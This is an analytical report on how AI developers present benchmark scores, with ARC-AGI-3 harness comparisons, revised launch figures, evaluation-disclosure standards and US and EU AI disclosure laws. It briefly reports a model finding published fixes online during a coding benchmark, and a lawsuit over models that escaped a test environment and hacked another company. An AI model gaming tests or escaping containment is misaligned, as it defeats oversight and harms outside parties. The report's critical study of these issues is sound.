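Parity therefore corresponds to a different percentile in each game. On the last level of r11l, the baseline is the sixth-lowest action count among ten players, so a model that finishes in one fewer action beats five of the ten and is at the 50th percentile. On the last level of sp80, only two of the twelve players finished, and the baseline is the higher of their action counts. A model that finishes in one fewer action beats that player and the ten who didn't finish, so it is at the 92nd percentile of everyone who played.

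GPT-4's bar exam percentile fell when Martínez compared it only with people who had passed. ARC Prize's baseline likewise makes a model look weaker than a comparison with all players would. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra scored higher, at 62.7% in the Standard harness, but on different games. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average, so "parity" looks like an understatement on this measure.

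The score can't show how far a model exceeds people, because it stops at 100%. *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, criticizes this cap and the lack of any analysis of how many people solve each game. Both criticisms are fair, though readers can do some of that analysis with the human data ARC Prize has published. The post goes too far in describing the score as a near-binary test of whether a model matches the best human. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as its baseline, but it switched to the median because a single lucky run could set the standard for everyone.

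The same revision raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%, which makes a perfect score slightly easier to get than ARC Prize suggests. ARC Prize says that a model with 100% has matched or beaten the baseline on every level. But in a game with five levels, a model that scores 115% on each of the first four needs only 70% on the last, so it can take 20% more actions than the baseline there and still score 100% overall. This also helps explain how Astra could miss the baseline on 4% of levels and lose only 1.4 points.

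Counting actions leaves out time and money. Testers had 20 to 30 minutes per game and earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved, but no extra for using fewer actions. ARC Prize puts their basic pay at about $13 per game attempted, while Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize chose actions because they show how much experience a player needs to learn a game, which is reasonable to measure. However, *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) cautions that human-like efficiency shouldn't define good reasoning.

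According to Franzen (2026), OpenAI said that Astra probably marks the onset of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". ARC Prize called Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

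### How ARC Prize verifies a score

Astra's 99.9% score has better outside support than most figures in OpenAI's launch post. ARC Prize owns the games and ran the test itself, whereas OpenAI owned much of FrontierMath and had most of the answers. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires developers to agree not to retain any data from the hidden games. ARC Prize also publishes its testing code, and its results pages include replays of a model's moves.

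It acknowledges that some of the games may leak over time, since they pass through the developers' servers. One of its safeguards is to watch the gap between scores on the public and hidden games. It is hard to know what gap to expect, because the paper describes the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, while the policy describes them as harder. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, which fits the paper's description.

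Developers can also train a model on games similar to the hidden ones. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, which is consistent with targeted training but doesn't prove it. Astra came out later still, so it could also have been trained on similar games. Systems built for these games can do well at them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline.

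ARC Prize takes money from the companies it tests. When it announced its verification programme, ARC Prize Verified, it also welcomed five AI labs as sponsors. It names its donors publicly and says they get no special access to hidden games and no influence over testing or publication. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab, such as shares or a job offer, must stay out of decisions about that lab. For an unreleased model, ARC Prize publishes the result within 30 days of the model's release, and a sponsor can't delay publication.

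A panel of academics reviews the policy and the methods. It started with four members and now has three: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. They don't review every result, so their involvement is only weak evidence that any particular score is accurate.

The Astra tests broke one of ARC Prize's published rules, which limits each run on the hidden games to $10,000. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also notes that it shows only systems below that cost. All 12 of Astra's runs cost more, the cheapest by over $7,000, and ARC Prize didn't mention an exception when it announced the results. The extra spending doesn't make the scores wrong, but the limit affects which models can get a verified score, so ARC Prize should explain when it applies.

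### Reading the launch table

In OpenAI's table, Astra's 99.9% appears beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, both from the official harness. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran Astra with "our responses API harness, which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. It doesn't name the settings there, give the score of 62.7% or say that the other two models ran under different conditions. The opening paragraph gives the 99.9% without mentioning the harness.

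OpenAI must have known the comparison was uneven, because it had argued five weeks earlier that the official harness understated Sol's ability. It could have printed Astra's Standard score in the same row or added a note about Sol's 38.3% on the public games.

Willison reported both of Astra's scores on launch day, after reading ARC Prize's post. TNW later acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without a caveat. TNW also reports that NVIDIA built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, so the model can score far above the 30.2% in the table when it has help.

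The conditions differ in other rows too, and OpenAI discloses most of this in footnotes:

| Test | Astra | A rival's score | Difference in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (programming) | 53.3% | Claude Fable 5: 53.5% | Astra had an extra message asking for clean, limited edits |
| ExploitGym (turning software flaws into attacks) | 42.4% | Claude Fable 5.1: 30.4% | Astra had no six-hour limit; the Claude score comes from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards |
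| HealthBench Professional (health questions) | 63.4% | Claude Fable 5.1: 58.1% | OpenAI ran the Claude models itself; Opus 5 answered when Fable 5.1 refused |

The FrontierCode message probably helped, because the grader on that benchmark penalises unrequested edits. OpenAI says the message resembles part of Astra's normal instructions in Codex and that nobody optimised it for the test. It also says the missing time limit on ExploitGym made little difference because its models work quickly.

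OpenAI's note that scores are "the maximum at any effort" also applies to ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored 1.3 points higher at maximum effort than at high effort. OpenAI's results table also includes benchmarks on which Astra scored lower than another model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Fable 5.1 also led by 4.5 points on Artificial Analysis' overall index, which the company has since revised.

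### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI published the launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, withdrew it, and restored it later that afternoon. The company said it couldn't disclose the reason for the withdrawal but that the benchmark figures were unrelated. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that figures for five benchmarks had changed, though several later changed back.

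| Score | Published values, in order | Model favoured by the first change |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2%, 2%, 4.2% | Astra |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2%, 9.4%, 12.2% | Sol |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8%, 78%, 83%, 87.8% | Astra |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83%, 80.5%, 83% | Astra |
| Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5%, 11.5%, 5.5% | Sol |
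| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7%, 57.9% | Astra |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6%, 58.1% | Fable 5.1 |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5%, 56.4% | Opus 5 |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that the company had made corrections so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance". Fable 5.1's larger drop, of nearly ten points on FrontierMath, was from 36 correct answers to 32 on the test's 41 private problems, and two single runs could differ by that much through chance. Astra's published lead went from four problems to eight, then to six, and back to four.

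OpenAI has given two explanations for Sol's scores on ExploitBench. It told Forlini that it might remove the 11.5% because that score came from a reasoning level customers can't buy. The post now shows 5.5% again, and in a note OpenAI calls that figure an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit, which real customers wouldn't face. The explanations may be compatible, but the first suggests that 5.5% better describes the product, while the second suggests that 11.5% does.

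The changes in the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes things up, are the hardest to assess. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's system card had "barely any details about the evaluation" and left out even the number of test items, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the standard error. The difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about 1.3 standard errors if the test had 200 items, which could easily be chance, but more than six if it had 5,000. Sol's rate fell by a similar number of points at the same time, so a change in the questions or the grading seems more likely to me than luck in Astra's run.

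Reuel and Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, found the changes unsurprising, because the model version, harness and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. TNW judged that most of the changes favoured OpenAI. Some of the temporary figures did, but most have since returned to their original values. Of the changes still on the page, one raises Astra's score by 0.2 points and two raise scores for Anthropic's models by 1.5 and 1.9 points. This makes it harder to argue that OpenAI deliberately inflated its results, though the temporary figures were visible when interest in the launch was greatest.

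The ARC-AGI-3 score had changed even before publication. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published post gives 99.9%, the high-effort result, so OpenAI probably switched to the better of two valid runs. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* still gave 98.6%, along with the old Terminal-Bench score. Forlini and TNW wrote that the live post listed 99.99%, a figure that appears in neither ARC Prize's table nor the current post.

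Chen suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score. OpenAI already keeps a change log for Astra's system card, but Forlini had to rely on the Internet Archive to track changes to the launch post, which far more people read.

### A different leader in each harness

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal adds that it reached that score only with the Provider Adapter. It scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the same harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

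The choice of harness can therefore change which model leads. OpenAI has the highest published score, but Anthropic leads when both models are run in the Standard harness. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would repeat the mistake in the September table.

OpenAI's own comparisons at the November launch were uneven in other ways. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra ran at its "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which another model substituted for it.

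Fable's lead in the Standard harness is also less certain than it looks, because the official test has 55 games and ARC Prize runs each model once. If every game were scored all or nothing, the two scores would have standard errors of 5.5 and 6.2 points, and the 8.7-point gap would be only about one standard error of the difference. The true error is smaller because games give partial credit and both models play the same ones, but calculating how much smaller would require the scores for each game.

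## Standards for reporting how an evaluation was run

ARC Prize publishes its ARC-AGI-3 results separately for each harness, which is the only reason readers can tell that Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra under equal conditions. Several groups have written voluntary standards, with a great deal of overlap, that would make such disclosure routine. The few audits so far suggest that developers leave out much of what the standards call for.

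### From model cards to Evaluation Cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its basic details and test results. Today's system cards descend from it. But *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original template predates general-purpose models. The template doesn't require a developer to link each claimed ability to a particular benchmark, prompt and scoring rule, so a developer can follow it and still leave readers unable to check a score.

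A much stricter standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), exists for one field, benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Researchers from groups including METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford's HAI wrote it with advice from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, the baselines for comparison and the interpretation.

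Each criterion has a minimum and a higher level for full credit. For the model version, the minimum is to state whether the developer tested the version it released. If the developer tested a different version, full credit requires an estimate of how much the two versions differ in ability. Such an estimate would have been useful in April 2025, when the version of o3 that OpenAI released was different from the one it had tested on FrontierMath.

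STREAM gives credit only for information in the model's own report. If the human scores appear only in the benchmark's original paper, the developer gets no credit for them, because readers shouldn't have to assemble the evidence. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for reporting a bad test thoroughly.

Dhar and colleagues, most of them at the University of Copenhagen, reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and then designed a shorter format called EvalCards, a set of tables for any general-purpose model. A card lists each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method. It also has space for outside risk assessments, and the developer is supposed to name a team that answers challenges to the results.

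The format is quick to read, but it has no dedicated field for the harness, the number of attempts, the margin of error or the reference population. One sample card lists the model Qwen3-4B-Base with a Codeforces rating of 842 and a percentile of 33.7. OpenAI had put a similar rating, 808, at the 11th percentile, so the percentile means little without a named reference population. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary.

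Evaluation Cards (June 2026) is a separate project, despite the similar name. Reuel and colleagues built it as a database and website rather than a form for developers to fill in. Its software collects published scores, notes who reported each one, and flags missing settings and disagreements between reports. It also traces loose labels to the exact test. For example, a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" is accuracy on MATH-500, as listed by Artificial Analysis.

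A model can appear in Evaluation Cards without its developer's cooperation. Reuel and colleagues chose this design because most earlier formats "remain proposals on paper". The leading developers publish model or system cards, but there is little sign that any has adopted STREAM or EvalCards.

### Government guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and address both developers and outside testers. They cover choosing a benchmark, running the test and reporting the results.

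Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST's draft recommends giving a confidence interval or standard error with each score and making claims no broader than the test supports. The draft also warns that internet access during a test can introduce contamination, as happened when Claude Opus 4.8 looked up published fixes on SWE-bench Pro. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds that NIST suggests considering results for each question alongside the average, and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Results for each question could help outsiders compare two models more precisely.

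The Princeton researchers wanted the draft to set firmer rules on repeated runs, which it treats mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. A model that scores 70% might fail the same tasks every time or fail different ones at random. Users can plan around consistent failures but not random ones, and they can't tell which kind a model has from a single run. In their own study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times.

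NIST then published AI 800-3, a guide to the statistics of benchmark scores. For the guide, NIST tested one family of statistical models on results from 22 AI models, including results on GPQA Diamond. In many cases, this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), joint guidance for outside testers that builds on the NIST draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Under the guidance, testers should grade every model's answers in the same way, but they may vary the prompts and settings to find each model's best performance. Both of Astra's September scores on ARC-AGI-3 are legitimate by this rule, as long as readers know which purpose each score serves.

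The network also advises testers who change a test partway through to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion piece for the network, Canada's innovation department (ISED) says evaluators should report at least the test's purpose, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Disclosing conflicts of interest would have revealed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath from the start.

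### What an outsider needs

An outsider needs the items below to check a score. Most of them come from these documents, and at least two of the documents call for each of the first eight. The remaining items are partly or wholly a synthesis, based on the problems with GPT-4's percentile and Astra's launch table.

| Item | What the developer should disclose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact checkpoint, whether customers can use it, and which safeguards were active | STREAM, ISED |
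| Task set | The benchmark's version, the number of tasks, and any omitted tasks with the reason | STREAM, ISED |
| Prompts | The full text, including any worked examples | STREAM, EvalCards, Evaluation Cards, ISED |
| Harness | Tools, memory, internet access, and limits on time or tokens | STREAM, Evaluation Cards |
| Effort | The reasoning setting, and whether the score is the best of several settings | STREAM, Evaluation Cards |
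| Attempts | Tries per task, the rule for choosing the answer that counts, and the number of runs averaged | STREAM, NIST draft |
| Grading | The scoring rule, the grader, and any check on the grader's accuracy | STREAM, EvalCards, international network, ISED |
| Uncertainty | A standard error or interval, and which sources of error it includes | STREAM, NIST draft, ISED |
| Human baseline | Who took the test, how many, and under what conditions; for a percentile, also the score distribution and the rule for ties | STREAM; the distribution and ties are additions |
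| Rivals' scores | Who measured each score, when, and under what conditions | Evaluation Cards in part; otherwise an addition |
| Revisions | The old and new values, the date and the reason | Addition |

Developers that followed the list would have reported the number of items in Astra's hallucination test and given a source for GPT-4's bar exam percentile.

The harness and the rule for choosing answers have changed scores far more than the number of runs averaged, so a developer with room for only a few details beside a headline score should probably put these two first. For a percentile, the reference population is also essential.

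Some items also become unnecessary if the developer publishes complete logs, as Epoch AI does for its own runs on GPQA Diamond. Outsiders can then check the prompts, answers and grades directly.

### o3 and the expert virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test is a good case for the list because its best-known result is a percentile. The test, published by Jasper Götting and colleagues in April 2025, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% and o3 scored 43.8%. The researchers reported that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts.

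Virology has many specialties, and few experts could fairly be tested on all of them. Each expert therefore answered questions from their own areas, and the researchers compared that score with o3's on the same questions. This favours the experts, which makes o3's 94% more impressive. The 94% is the share of these comparisons in which o3 scored higher, and it differs from an ordinary percentile because each comparison used a different set of questions.

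Luck strongly affects the results of short contests. Suppose that every expert would get 22% of such questions right in the long run, that o3 would get 44%, and that each contest has 20 questions. If their scores are independent, o3 would win only about 91% of the contests, tie in 4% and lose in 5%. The experts who matched or beat o3 were not necessarily better than o3 at these questions. The rule for counting ties can also change the result by several percentage points.

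The percentile doesn't show how many experts took part. There could have been as few as 16, since outscoring 15 of them would put o3 above 94% of the group, after rounding. If there were 36 experts, o3 would have outscored 34, and a 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 82% to 98%. With 360 experts, the interval would narrow to between 92% and 96%. These intervals assume that the participants were typical of expert virologists, which depends on how the researchers recruited them.

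According to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, OpenAI's system card for o3 used a different version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, recommends requiring all the correct answers, which is much harder. With five options, for example, a random guess has a 20% chance of picking the single correct answer but only about a 3% chance of picking the complete set.

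The question format affected whether o3 appeared to improve on the older o1. Both models scored 59% in OpenAI's card, but in SecureBio's recommended format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a gap of more than two standard errors. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated. The tie could also be due to chance, which could hide a true gap of several points on about 320 questions. SecureBio published its recommendation after the card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

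The 94% and the experts' average of 22.1% both come from the harder format. A reader who compared that average with the 59% in OpenAI's card would see a gap of 37 points, but the gap is 22 points when both scores come from the harder format. Readers could easily make the same mistake with Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives a score in the easier format and no human score. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' score to Google's chart, they had to warn readers that it came from the harder format.

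A system card that cites the 94% should therefore add:

- the answer format and the version of the question set
- the number of experts, how the researchers recruited them, and the time and tools they had
- how many questions each expert answered, who matched the questions to specialties, and how ties counted
- o3's checkpoint, prompt, tools, effort and number of attempts
- a confidence interval for the 94% as well as for o3's score
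- who ran the test on o3 and who tested the experts.

Most of this would fit in a paragraph.

### How much developers disclose

Reed and colleagues also checked three whole reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives. Of these, 8 were each fully met by at least one report for at least one test, 8 were partly met at best, and 7 were not met by any report.

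Individual tests scored lower than this combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

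The audit measures the developers' reporting habits, since STREAM didn't exist when they wrote these reports. It probably makes the industry look better than it was, because Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. All three auditors had helped write STREAM, and although they sent their findings to the companies for comment, another group might have graded some criteria differently. The auditors thought reports were becoming more detailed, so newer ones may do better.

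The survey behind Evaluation Cards is much larger but less detailed. Reuel and colleagues looked for a few basic settings that an outsider needs to rerun an evaluation, such as the randomness setting and the maximum answer length. At least one was missing for 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task in several steps, details of the plan and limits of the test were always missing.

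For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained 0.0% of these settings and the outsiders' records contained 16.6%. The 0.0% probably understates what developers publish. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, for instance, describes the effort, sampling settings and number of trials behind its main results. A database that relies on automatic extraction can easily miss a sentence on page 150 of a PDF. The survey is therefore better evidence that settings are hard to find than that nobody publishes them.

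Dhar and colleagues searched public documents by hand to fill in cards for three models and still found large gaps. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish the metric or the prompting method for any of 13 capability benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the metric was missing for 6 of 11. Even the developers of OLMo 2, an unusually open model, gave only one average safety score for six datasets, so readers couldn't tell on which risks the model did badly.

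AI companies rated in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic assessment, averaged about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages aren't exactly comparable because the 2025 edition added indicators and companies. The index also covers topics such as training data and the use of models after release, so a company could lose many points there and still describe its benchmark tests well.

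Benchmark creators, like companies, often report results poorly. *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. A developer that copies how the creators report results will usually leave out the uncertainty too.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Publishing test questions can spoil a benchmark, and in fields such as virology it can spread dangerous knowledge. ISED advises testers to withhold hazardous data, methods for getting around safeguards, and a large share of the test questions. It suggests giving the public, trusted institutions and the model's developer different levels of detail.

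This is a good reason to withhold some items on the list, but not most. The number of experts, the checkpoint and the number of attempts reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. Under STREAM, the developer can show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement in the report. Publishing a single sample question, with parts blacked out if necessary, also carries little risk of contamination. Secrecy also has drawbacks, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

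The value of an outside statement depends on how much access the reviewer had. An institute that sees only a summary a few days before launch can't confirm much. Developers may also regard their prompts and harnesses as trade secrets, and a redacted version won't let a competitor repeat the test exactly. In that case, the developer could at least publish a second score from a standard harness.

Another worry is that nobody will fill in or read long checklists. Reuel and colleagues share this worry, arguing that forms and checklists duplicate work and have never caught on widely. Some system cards are already very long, and making them longer might make the important settings even harder to find.

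Length matters less if the details follow a consistent format. Most readers need only one line below a score, while specialists and software can use the full record. Evaluation Cards has a plain-language summary for policymakers and a research view with the settings. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of STREAM's criteria, and they provide a three-page template. Developers already have most of the information, since they must choose a prompt and a harness to run a test.

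A checklist makes selective reporting easier to notice, because readers can check for omissions against a known list, but it can't change the reasons for it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of benchmark criticism, attributes many of the problems with benchmarks to misaligned incentives and commercial competition. A company could fill in every field and still publish only the tests on which its model did well.

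The order in which a benchmark ranks models may be more reliable than their exact scores. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of benchmarks* (2024) names the "external validity of model rankings" as one of its themes, meaning whether models keep their order outside the original test. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising images. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it. The models' accuracy fell by more than ten points, but their order hardly changed. If that is typical, an evaluation setting that shifts every model's score by a similar amount does little harm, and readers can trust the order while ignoring the percentages.

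The argument for rankings holds when all the models are tested under the same conditions. In launch tables they often aren't, as OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 comparison for Astra showed. Readers need to know the settings to judge whether a ranking is fair, so the argument for rankings also supports disclosing them. Rankings also exaggerate small differences, such as those at the top of GPQA Diamond.

Hardt's argument offers even less support for percentiles, which rank a model among people. Two image classifiers may lose similar amounts of accuracy on a new test because they learned from the same data in similar ways, but there is no reason to expect the same of a model and a virologist. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists skewed comparisons between humans and machines among the known problems with benchmarks. A new set of virology questions could leave o3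 ahead of every other model but move it well above or below the 94th percentile of experts.

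## What the law requires developers to disclose

STREAM and NIST's guidance are voluntary. Newer AI statutes require large developers to disclose some of their testing, but mostly tests for severe dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An inflated coding score or percentile in a launch post falls mainly under older advertising and fraud laws, which penalise misleading claims after the fact but rarely require a company to publish how it got the result.

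The main AI statutes are the European Union's AI Act and three American state laws.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | August 2, 2025; fines a year later | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028; ban on false statements a year earlier |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training calculations and yearly revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
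| What they disclose about evaluations | Methods and results, mostly to the regulator | A public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | As in California | As in California |
| Outside check | External evaluators, under a voluntary code with two exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

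### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), gives the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary and helps providers comply with the Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

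Before putting a model on the market, a signatory to the EU's code of practice sends the AI Office a Model Report on how it identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, according to the law firm BCLP. Under the code, the evaluations behind the report should have internal validity (the result is sound for the setup tested), external validity (it holds outside that setup) and reproducibility. Testers must also try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. A harness that limited a model's performance, as the official one did with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, would be a serious fault in a test of hacking ability.

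According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories also need independent external evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or can show that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the evidence for similar safety, so a misleading score could help a company avoid external evaluation.

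Signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can ask for much more. Annex XI of the Act requires providers of these models to keep a detailed description of their evaluation methods and results, including those unrelated to severe risks. The Office could probably use this requirement to get the undisclosed number of items in Astra's hallucination test. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that answer such requests with misleading information, so any record of enforcement is at most four months old.

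### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

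With each new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report that lists basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. These required facts don't include test scores. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A one-sentence statement that no outsider took part would apparently satisfy that last requirement. The developer can put all this in its system card. It can redact trade secrets if it explains the redactions and keeps the original for five years.

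According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits before passing the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may catch only fairly egregious violations. The law's whistleblower protections partly answer this objection because they cover the employees who assess these risks, who would be among the first to notice a false report. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

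SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own published safety framework. Late amendments exempted statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a later committee analysis. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

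California doesn't appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 yet. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised to do, so rerunning a test would not have settled it.

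On November 16, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The state's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, come from older laws. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and it seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. Outsiders can struggle to get the facts even with a subpoena. The attorney general's office complains that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed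 questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's, including the statement on outside evaluators. When Hochul signed the Act in December, she announced that its penalties would also cover false statements.

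The main difference is that the New York Department of Financial Services runs the system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department gets broad power to make and enforce rules. It might therefore be able to demand more detail about evaluations without a new statute.

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and that the developer must publish a redacted report. The auditors check compliance with the Act and the company's safety framework, so a developer could pass even if its launch post compared two coding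 scores from different harnesses.

A lawsuit over a different statute could weaken all three state laws. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argues that a California law requiring summaries of training data violates its right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling broad enough to undo other disclosure laws. Bans on false statements are probably safer, because the US Constitution gives misleading commercial claims little protection.

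### Rules against deceptive advertising

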